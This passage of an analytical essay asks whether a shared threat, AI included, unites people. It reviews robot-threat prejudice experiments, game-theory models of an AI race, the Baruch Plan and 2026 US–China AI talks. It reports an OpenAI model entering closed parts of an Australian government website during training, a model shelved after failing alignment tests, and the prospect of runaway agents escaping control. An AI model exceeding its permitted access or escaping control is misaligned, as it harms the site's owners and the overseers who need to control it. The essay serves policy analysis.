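Governments were slower to help each other. When Italy asked other European Union countries for masks that February, none sent any at first, and France and Germany soon restricted their own mask exports. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new limits on exports of medical supplies and other goods. COVAX, a global vaccine-sharing programme, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, a major producer, stopped most exports during its own outbreak.

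Running an errand for a neighbor takes an hour, whereas a government that gives away scarce vaccines asks its own citizens to wait. Suppose a million doses would save 100 lives if they went to young adults at home, or 1,000 if they went to nurses and old people abroad. A government would send them abroad only if it valued a foreign life at more than a tenth of a life at home. Slowing the virus abroad would also protect people at home, but other countries would get most of the benefit, so each government would be tempted to leave donations to others.

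Countries did cooperate in some ways. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, which allowed researchers elsewhere to start work on vaccines almost immediately. In July, the European Union's governments agreed to jointly borrow up to €750 billion for economic recovery. This fits the conditions drawn from Stein's review, since they had shared institutions that could raise and distribute the money. World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, without the United States, and they left the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines to a later annex.

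Rivals cooperated better against smallpox than against COVID-19. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. Neither country had to go without vaccine to take part, and each could save money by ending vaccination at home once the disease was gone. This suggests that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger when doing so requires little sacrifice and leaves neither at a disadvantage. COVID-19 was the more urgent threat in 2020, but that urgency gave countries more reason to keep masks and vaccine doses for their own people.

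### How far this evidence can go

The wars and disasters in these studies ended with most people still alive. In Barceló's collection, researchers typically measured people's attitudes and behaviour 11 years after the violence. They could not survey communities that failed to cooperate and did not survive, so the evidence probably makes danger look better for cooperation than it is. Ten countries account for almost half of the studies in the collection, and long wars in Angola and Somalia have received little attention.

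In most of the studies, the threat came from other people, which may itself increase cooperation. In one public goods experiment, people contributed more when the threat was human than when it was not. Some of the loyalty that researchers found may also be tied to hatred of a particular enemy, which an earthquake or a virus would not inspire to the same degree.

If everyone were in danger, there would also be no one safe enough to help. Much of the help after disasters and shootings came from people who had seen the harm but escaped it. Sierra Leone's peace followed the arrival of British and United Nations troops, whose own countries were not at risk.

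## Whether people treat machines as a common threat

War tends to make people more loyal to their own village or ethnic group but does little to make them kinder to outsiders. Machines might have a broader effect, because any two people have more in common with each other than with a machine. If people came to see machines as outsiders, their loyalty might extend to all of humanity.

Psychologists have tested this idea by reminding people of robots and then measuring their attitudes toward other people. A North American team found that the reminders reduced prejudice, but a Chinese team found that feeling threatened by robots made people less willing to help. The robots in these experiments mostly threatened people's jobs, and sometimes posed no threat, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a threat of extinction.

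### Experiments in which robots reduced prejudice

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reported six studies in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* They expected robots to make the differences between people look small, writing that "Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, but at least they eat." They reported 3,312 participants in total, but the samples they describe add up to about 3,020.

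In one experiment, 323 people read a short news article that either described robots taking over human jobs or called this largely a myth. They then answered questions about immigrants and about people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. Those whose article described robots taking jobs listed an average of 0.38 of these four groups as unwelcome neighbours, compared with 0.59 for the other readers. They also reported less anxiety about the groups and agreed slightly less with hostile statements about immigrants.

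All three differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one reader of each article at random, the one who had read that robots were here to stay would be more tolerant about 56 per cent of the time. The p values, which give the chance of a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect, were 0.044, 0.048 and 0.09. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so two of the results were barely significant and the third was not. If an experiment's result is barely significant, a repeat has about an even chance of producing a significant result, even if the effect is as large as it first appeared.

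There was also no neutral article for comparison, so it is unclear whether reading that robots were here to stay made people more tolerant or reading that they were a fad made people less tolerant.

In another experiment, 729 participants played a wage-setting game. They imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers shown in photographs. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When about a quarter of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and White workers fell from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could easily be due to chance.

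The average bonus was about $100, so even the larger gap was small, and the money was imaginary. Participants also read that the robots lived and worked beside people with roughly equal status. If robots like these reduce discrimination, it is probably because they are different from people, not because they pose a common threat.

Two other experiments produced clearer results but also had weaknesses. In one, 599 people rated members of the four groups as a spouse for their child, a boss, a politician, a doctor and a military commander. Those who also had to rate a humanoid robot scored the human groups about 8 points higher out of 100. The groups may simply have looked better in comparison with a robot. In the other, some of the 607 participants read that robots might soon marry people and run for office, and were asked to consider how they would then feel about other humans. They rated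 the groups about 5 points higher than people who had read a neutral text, but the request made it easy to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

In one experiment, 583 people wrote about the growing robot workforce, a time when they had felt anxious, or what they had eaten for breakfast. They then sorted 12 groups by whether they saw each as belonging with themselves. Those who wrote about robots included about one more group than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task distracted people from what they had written.

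### Experiments in which robots made people less helpful

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies suggesting that seeing robots as a threat makes people less pro-social, not more. Two used large European surveys. Among 26,751 people surveyed in 2012, those who saw robots as more of a threat were less supportive of the European Union's humanitarian aid for people in other parts of the world.

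The other survey, of 27,901 people in 2017, is weaker evidence because it compared each person's fear of robots with the generosity of their whole country. It can show that fearful people tend to live in less generous countries, but not that they are less generous themselves, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A questionnaire of 148 people did compare individuals and found that those who felt more threatened were less inclined to help.

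The experiments are better evidence because the researchers decided at random who would feel more threatened. These are the results on scales from 1 to 7, where a higher score means more willingness to help:

| People | How the researchers raised the threat | Whom they would help | Low threat | High threat | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270 | Video of capable robots instead of clumsy ones | People in general | 5.44 | 5.20 | 0.023 |
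| 270 | Writing about threats from robots instead of help from them | People in eight everyday situations | 5.11 | 4.86 | 0.023 |
| 200 | News article saying robots would take jobs | A named outsider | 4.26 | 3.76 | 0.007 |
| 200 | The same article | A named member of their own group | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.90 |
| 270 | The same article | People in general | 5.79 | 5.60 | 0.029 |

In a final experiment, 161 people at a university wrote either about threats from robots or about robots helping people. Each then wrote a letter of encouragement to children in poor, remote areas. Letters from those who had written about threats were about 40 per cent shorter on average (p = 0.043). The lengths varied so much that a few long letters could have accounted for much of the difference.

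These effects are about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly as large as the ones Jackson and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction. The evidence for them has similar weaknesses. The video of clumsy robots was funny, and its effect fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers controlled for how much people enjoyed it. People who wrote about robots helping humans may have been thinking about helpfulness.

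The run of successes is also a little surprising. Apart from the experiment on insiders and outsiders, all four had p values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the true effects were exactly as large as those observed, each of the four had a 53 to 63 per cent chance of a significant result, and the chance of all four succeeding was only about one in eight. Luck or selective reporting may therefore have played a part. Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, registered three of their experiments in advance and reported the one that failed.

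Part of the Chinese research measured something close to the fear of extinction by asking people whether they were confident in humanity's survival and worried about its future. People who felt more threatened by robots were more worried, and those who were more worried were less willing to help. Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may think there will not be enough jobs for everyone, or that robots will hurt some groups much more than others. They may also find it hard to direct their hostility at a machine that does not seem to have a full mind, and so look for scapegoats among other people.

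### Automation and immigrants

Research on immigration gives some support to the idea of scapegoats. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reported 12 studies with 31,581 people. In seven sets of survey data from the United States and Europe, collected between 1986 and 2017, people who were more worried about automation had more negative views of immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, the link held after the researchers controlled for political views and for worries about unions, inflation and companies moving jobs abroad.

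Their last study was an experiment in which participants read about a company that needed to cut costs. Some read that it would restructure and shrink certain departments, and others that it would automate many tasks. Participants then decided what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off. Those who had read about automation chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrants, although nothing in the scenario made immigrants responsible for the automation.

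Jackson and colleagues began with a survey of 181 people that seems to contradict this, because those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about other human groups. Part of the disagreement may arise because, for some of the analysis, they subtracted each person's average answer from their individual answers to remove a general habit of giving high or low ratings.

Suppose Ann rates her anxiety about robots at 6 and about immigrants at 4, while Ben rates both at 2. Ann is more anxious about both. But subtracting each person's average rating leaves Ann at +1 for robots and -1 for immigrants, and Ben at 0 for both. Ann now appears more worried than Ben about robots but less worried about immigrants. Both findings could be true, since anxious people may worry more about everything, while people with the same overall anxiety may differ in what they worry about most. This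 is probably not the whole explanation, because Gamez-Djokic and Waytz had already allowed for several other worries.

People at risk of losing their jobs to machines may also blame the wrong cause. *Misattributed blame* (2021) used a national survey from the 2016 American election and found that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want limits on immigration.

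The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three studies, described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), that tested whether telling people about automation would change their views on immigration and trade. People who learned that automation was the bigger threat to jobs kept the same views, which suggests that ignorance about automation does not explain them. The information did not unite people with foreigners against the machines, but it did not make them more hostile to foreigners either.

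### Why the results differ

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either team's experiments. Xu and colleagues came closest by adapting the news articles that Jackson and colleagues had used. Articles with much the same message, that robots would take people's jobs, made people less prejudiced in one study and less helpful to outsiders in another.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how people picture automation. A humanoid robot in a factory may look like a member of another group, which makes other people seem more alike, while a self-service checkout is just a machine that leaves people fewer jobs to compete for. They also found in data from 37 countries that prejudice had risen more where automation had spread fastest, partly because unemployment had risen there too. Their account could explain why imaginary robot colleagues reduced discrimination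 while real automation is associated with hostility, but not why such similar articles had opposite effects.

The two teams also measured different things. Jackson and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes to broad groups, such as immigrants, whereas Xu and colleagues asked how much people wanted to help. Someone could become more willing to live next to immigrants and still be less willing to give up time to help them. Participants in the Chinese experiment also chose and named the "outsider" themselves, so they may often have picked someone they already disliked. Responding to a common threat requires people to make sacrifices for each other, so the Chinese measures are more relevant here, although most of them recorded only what people said they would do.

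Country alone probably does not explain the conflicting results, because Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found hostility in the United States, and some evidence from China suggests unity. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* includes a survey of 981 people in China. Those who agreed more strongly that AI would replace almost all jobs identified slightly more with humanity as a whole, relative to how much they identified with other Chinese people. The survey cannot show which caused which.

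The same researchers also compared 137 Chinese people surveyed in early January 2020 with 182 surveyed that June, after COVID-19 had spread. The June group identified more strongly with their country, but not with humanity, so a threat to everyone had apparently increased only national loyalty.

Trust in institutions may matter more than nationality. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes newer experiments by some of the same Chinese researchers, with 270, 400 and 458 people. Feeling threatened by robots lowered people's sense of control over their lives and made them prefer strict hierarchies. In the largest experiment, this happened when people had read that society lacked the laws to deal with AI, but not when they had read that it was well prepared. This suggests that people react differently to machines when they think someone is dealing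 with the problem. People who prefer hierarchy may still cooperate, though, and research on outside conflict suggests that strong leadership can help a group unite.

A better test would use the same articles in both countries, add a neutral article, and measure prejudice and real gifts to strangers. About 525 people would need to read each article in each country to give the test a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment on insiders and outsiders had only 100 people in each group.

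### Whether the prospect of extinction moves people

Losing a job to a robot is a much smaller threat than a superintelligence killing everyone. The larger threat might unite people even if the smaller one divides them, but they would first have to take it seriously enough to act.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn what would make people more likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three on each theme. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages.

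Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only compares the messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act. The test also did not record whether anyone signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message could lower a theme's average a lot, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The test is good evidence that warnings of extinction are less persuasive than warnings about jobs, but not that they have no effect.

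Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence public opinion, but they point out that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people might take extinction by machines more seriously after a smaller disaster, provided they could tell what had caused it.

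Free-riding alone cannot explain the ranking. One more signature does very little for a campaign about either jobs or extinction, so people have equal reason to leave both to others.

But the themes differ in whether people can protect themselves alone. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs seldom connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Weisel and Zultan's experiments also suggested that people are less likely to help their group when they think of a danger as personal. So the messages that people find most compelling may lead them to retrain instead of campaigning together. People can only prevent extinction by acting together, but warnings about it seem to put them off.

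In various polls, about 60 per cent of people have expressed concern about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Because people give other problems priority, their concern about AI is a weak basis for asking them to make large sacrifices.

### Whether machines are the enemy at all

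Machines could act as a common enemy only if people agreed that they were one. In the five-country survey, 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Men and richer people were more optimistic, while women and poorer people were more worried about its possible harms. In a 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, more than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, although 84 per cent thought AI needed careful management.

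Many people who distrust AI seem to distrust the people who build or use it. In the five-country survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. In an American poll, 77 per cent worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives harder. People who think this may well organise, but against companies and politicians, who are also part of the threatened group.

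The people who build AI also disagree about whether machines are a common threat. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children" in 1988, and thought people should be glad to have such heirs. The physicist Max Tegmark has described an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for putting human life ahead of digital life. Someone with Page's view would see uniting against machines as a kind of prejudice.

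In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who would fight to prevent it. In his scenario, the war starts before the machines exist.

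## Whether states and companies gain by restraint

De Garis's war could start before any superintelligence exists because people would be fighting over whether to build one. A superintelligence, unlike an invading army, will arrive only if some of the people it threatens keep building it, and they can profit from the work long before it becomes dangerous. The simplest defence is therefore to hold back, but anyone who does so gives up those gains and may lose them to a rival who keeps building.

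### What each party gives up

Suppose an AI company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend three months on extra safety tests and still release its product first, but if it spends nine, the rival will release first, perhaps without any extra tests. The extra tests give the company a safer product and possibly the trust of customers and regulators, but it loses sales during the delay and may lose its lead for good.

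The leading company's owners also bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose an early release would earn them $50 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, far more than the owners would earn. But they cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is $10 billion, so they gain by going ahead. They have more reason for care if the disaster would kill them too, but a selfish owner would still count only their own life among the eight billion at risk.

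A company that trails in AI development gains most if the leader holds back while it continues. If both hold back, it stays behind. It therefore has selfish reasons both to call for a pause and to ignore one. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he founded the AI company xAI the same year. He may have been sincere both times, since a person can want everyone to stop without wanting to be the only one who does. The letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026), but no leading company paused.

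A government can order every company within its borders to stop at the same time, so that none falls behind a domestic rival, though they could still fall behind foreign companies. The government would lose tax revenue, economic growth and possibly a military advantage. The benefit would be avoiding a disaster, but it is hard to campaign at the next election on something that did not happen.

A researcher who resigns gives up a high salary and interesting work, and changes very little. If a company with 2,000 researchers loses one, cannot replace them, and slows down in proportion, a year's progress takes about four hours longer. Researchers may also tell themselves that a less careful person would take their place. Each of them could be right, and the work would continue even if they all wanted it to stop.

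### A model of two rival states

Critics of a pause usually think states are in a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral pause would give China an enormous advantage, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues built a model to test whether racing always benefits those who race. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

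In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its machine, both states get −C, where C is the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning.

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a risk it would avoid by pausing. If both states make the same choice, one with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ is uncertainty. But racing makes a state faster, which adds 0.15 to Δ if its rival pauses.

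Take two equal states, with Δ at 0, W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. Your payoffs are then:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You pause** | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.1226C |
| **You race** | 0.695 − 0.1226C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If you race while your rival pauses, you win safely about 69.5 per cent of the time, and disaster follows about 12.3 per cent of the time. Once C is above about 1.6, you do better to pause too, so a mutual pause is stable.

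If your rival races, pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. This figure is so much higher because pausing alone does little to prevent disaster. It lowers your chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win.

Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and each state's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. The payoffs show how much trust it needs:

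| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | You race alone | You pause alone | Both race | Pausing is better if the chance that the other pauses is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | 0% |

This supports the view that a common threat unites people, at least when there are only two parties. As the danger grows, restraint first becomes possible and then requires less trust. A government that thinks losing control would be four times as bad as winning would be good can pause even if it suspects its rival will probably cheat.

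### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both race or both pause, depending on what they expect of each other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Subversion occurs only when one state has a clear lead. The leader pauses and the other state, which they call the laggard, races to overtake it.

Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. It gains so little from racing that it pauses when C is above about 1.4, even if the laggard races. But if the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, so it joins the pause only when C is above about 3.6. When C is between these figures, the laggard exploits the leader's pause by racing.

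When one state has a clear lead and C is above 3.6, though, both states pause without needing to trust each other. Equal rivals need some trust until C reaches 8.9. A clear lead therefore makes restraint harder when people are moderately afraid and easier when they are very afraid.

The United States and China could fit either description. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that the best American chatbot beat the best Chinese one only about 55 per cent of the time in user comparisons published in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If chips decide the race, American limits on selling them to China widen the gap, which could make China less willing to join a pause.

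### Other models of the race

Earlier models disagree mostly about how bad losing control would be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed. They assume that losing control is never worse for a team than seeing its worst enemy win, so a team that hates its rivals has little to lose by taking risks. They find that danger increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

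They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping a few precautions could put it ahead. This complicates the usual advice that rivals should inspect each other. Inspectors can make a pause safer by confirming that a rival has stopped, but if they also reveal how close the rival is to success, they may set off a race to finish first.

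Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. People justify racing on the grounds that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. Katzke and Futerman argued that, if so, a state about to be overtaken might go to war to prevent it, and a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if anyone lost control of it. In their view, the race becomes more dangerous as the prize grows, so rational states should prefer to hold back together.

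Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation published a model in 2026 that allows for both kinds of game. According to Roussel and colleagues, it accounts for states' beliefs about the costs and timing, and for the returns they earn before anyone reaches the goal. Those returns matter a great deal to companies, which sell each new model they develop. In the example with equal rivals, if racing also earned a tenth of the value of winning before anyone won, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were above 2.4, instead of 1.6.

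### Testing the assumptions

Other changes to that example can move the threshold further. In the table below, the figures for a smaller prize, more uncertainty and a clear lead come from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. The other figures come from extensions of their model.

| Change to the example | A mutual pause is stable if C is above about |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 |
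| Uncertainty (σ) is 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One state has an 88% chance of winning | 3.6 |
| Five equal rivals | 3.1 |
| Ten equal rivals | 3.7 |
| Rivals catch a cheat halfway and race too | 0.5 |
| The states think racing carries a 5% risk, with the same gain in speed | 6.8 |
| The pause lasts for ever and is worth 0.3 to each state | 3.2 |

The model has two players because few states have enough computers and skilled people to compete. This assumption seems reasonable for governments but less so for companies. With more rivals, each player has a smaller chance of winning by waiting, which makes racing more tempting, and must trust more of them.

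Each state in the model chooses only once, which probably makes restraint look harder than it is. A real state that discovered cheating could start racing again, so the cheat would lose part of its head start while still facing the full risk of disaster. The ability to detect cheating therefore matters about as much as fear does. The race in the model also ends once somebody wins, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, with a further risk of disaster.

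When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, without any risk. The pause is therefore more like two projects proceeding carefully than a moratorium that shuts both down. A permanent halt would give each state whatever it values in a world without superintelligence, so a state that expected enormous benefits from the technology would have to be more afraid to accept a halt than to accept a pause.

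Their measure of uncertainty has a similar problem. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side or the other always wins. It actually measures how much the winner depends on luck rather than speed.

The most doubtful assumption is that both states agree on the risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction in these surveys is often about 5 per cent, though the researchers think other catastrophes are more likely. Most of the survey questions were about the dangers of advanced AI in general, not how much of the danger a pause would remove. If two equal states both put C at 10, but one thinks racing carries a 15 per cent risk and the other thinks it is 1 per cent, the first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does.

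Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and the new government institutes for testing AI. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which shows that a government's view of the risk can change quickly even when the risk stays the same.

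### The Baruch Plan

States have tried before to stop a dangerous technology early. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards, and send inspectors everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating.

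The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed later. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Americans would have had to give up their advantage under the Soviet plan before they could check Soviet compliance.

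In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect if the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In the model's terms, the Soviet Union was a laggard that did not think the danger was great enough to justify accepting second place.

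The two sides reached agreements later, after both had built large arsenals and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had nearly led to war. In 1963, they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Treaties in 1972 limited missiles and missile defences, and spy satellites let each side count the other's launchers. These agreements required much less than Baruch had proposed, since neither side had to give up its bombs or trust the other much.

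The danger from superintelligence is more evenly shared than that from nuclear weapons, because a machine that escaped control could kill its builders too. This should make restraint easier. But the Cold War agreements came only after a rough balance of power and a bad scare, and states may not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. Data centres are also harder to interpret from space than missile silos, since the same computers can train a dangerous system or recommend films.

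### Two summits and a hotline

The United States and China may have had a small scare in the spring of 2026. According to Huxiu, which cites a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the resulting report and saw that it was baseless.

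Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University traces the idea to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials had met once before, in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as mostly "setting up the table".

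Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a more definite plan. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would create a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and reports that the next round will be in November.

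It is unclear whether that round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, but a Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. In a Caixin column on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for November. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it.

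Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Huxiu adds that the two sides have not settled who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security. Without agreed rules, one side could mistake an accident for an attack, which the channel is meant to prevent.

A warning also exposes the sender's own failure, and a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during a training exercise. Australia's government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A rival government may wait longer for such news than the three months a friendly one did.

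Bessent said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention this agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also said the leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant.

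### Promises by companies and smaller groups of states

On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Because all six have the same deadlines, none falls behind the others by complying. But the companies will not have to slow down unless the auditors find a problem and somebody acts on it.

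The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). A company that signed gives up little to those that didn't, which probably explains both why it was willing to sign and why the promise offers so little protection.

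Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The American government had already rejected any such framework. After the September summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

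### Who gave up what, and why

A state or company that fears AI enough to hold back should be willing to lose something by it. Most of the steps taken in 2026 required very little:

| Step | Kind | What it required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue | Talk | Officials' time |
| US–China incident channel | Voluntary promise | Admitting failures to a rival, if either side uses it |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Voluntary promise, as Bessent describes it | Little, and nobody has announced any inspections |
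| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Paying for safety teams and auditors |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promise | Some testing and sharing of information |
| Guterres's appeal | Talk | Nothing |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly restraint | Sales of a finished model |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company acted without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so commercial caution could explain the decision as well as fear of disaster could. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

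Fear of AI seems to have contributed to the agreements between the United States and China. Before the September summit, Bessent named AI agents that escape control as one of the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). In November he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A runaway agent is a threat to both countries, while a misunderstanding is dangerous because they are afraid of each other.

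The mistake over the cargo ship belongs to the second kind. Huxiu points out that CNN revealed it on 18 September, that American and Chinese officials met in New York two days later, and that the agreement followed within a week. Neither government has said that these events are connected. The two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks, so CNN's report can at most have sped up the talks or led them to add the hotline.

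Trade gave both leaders another reason to get along. The summits also dealt with tariffs, farm exports and rare earths, the metals that chip and weapon makers need from China. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how both countries eased pressure around the time of the May summit, with the United States relaxing some limits on AI chips and China suspending controls on rare earths until November. A dialogue on AI was easy to add while relations were improving, but it might not continue if the two countries had a worse quarrel about something else.

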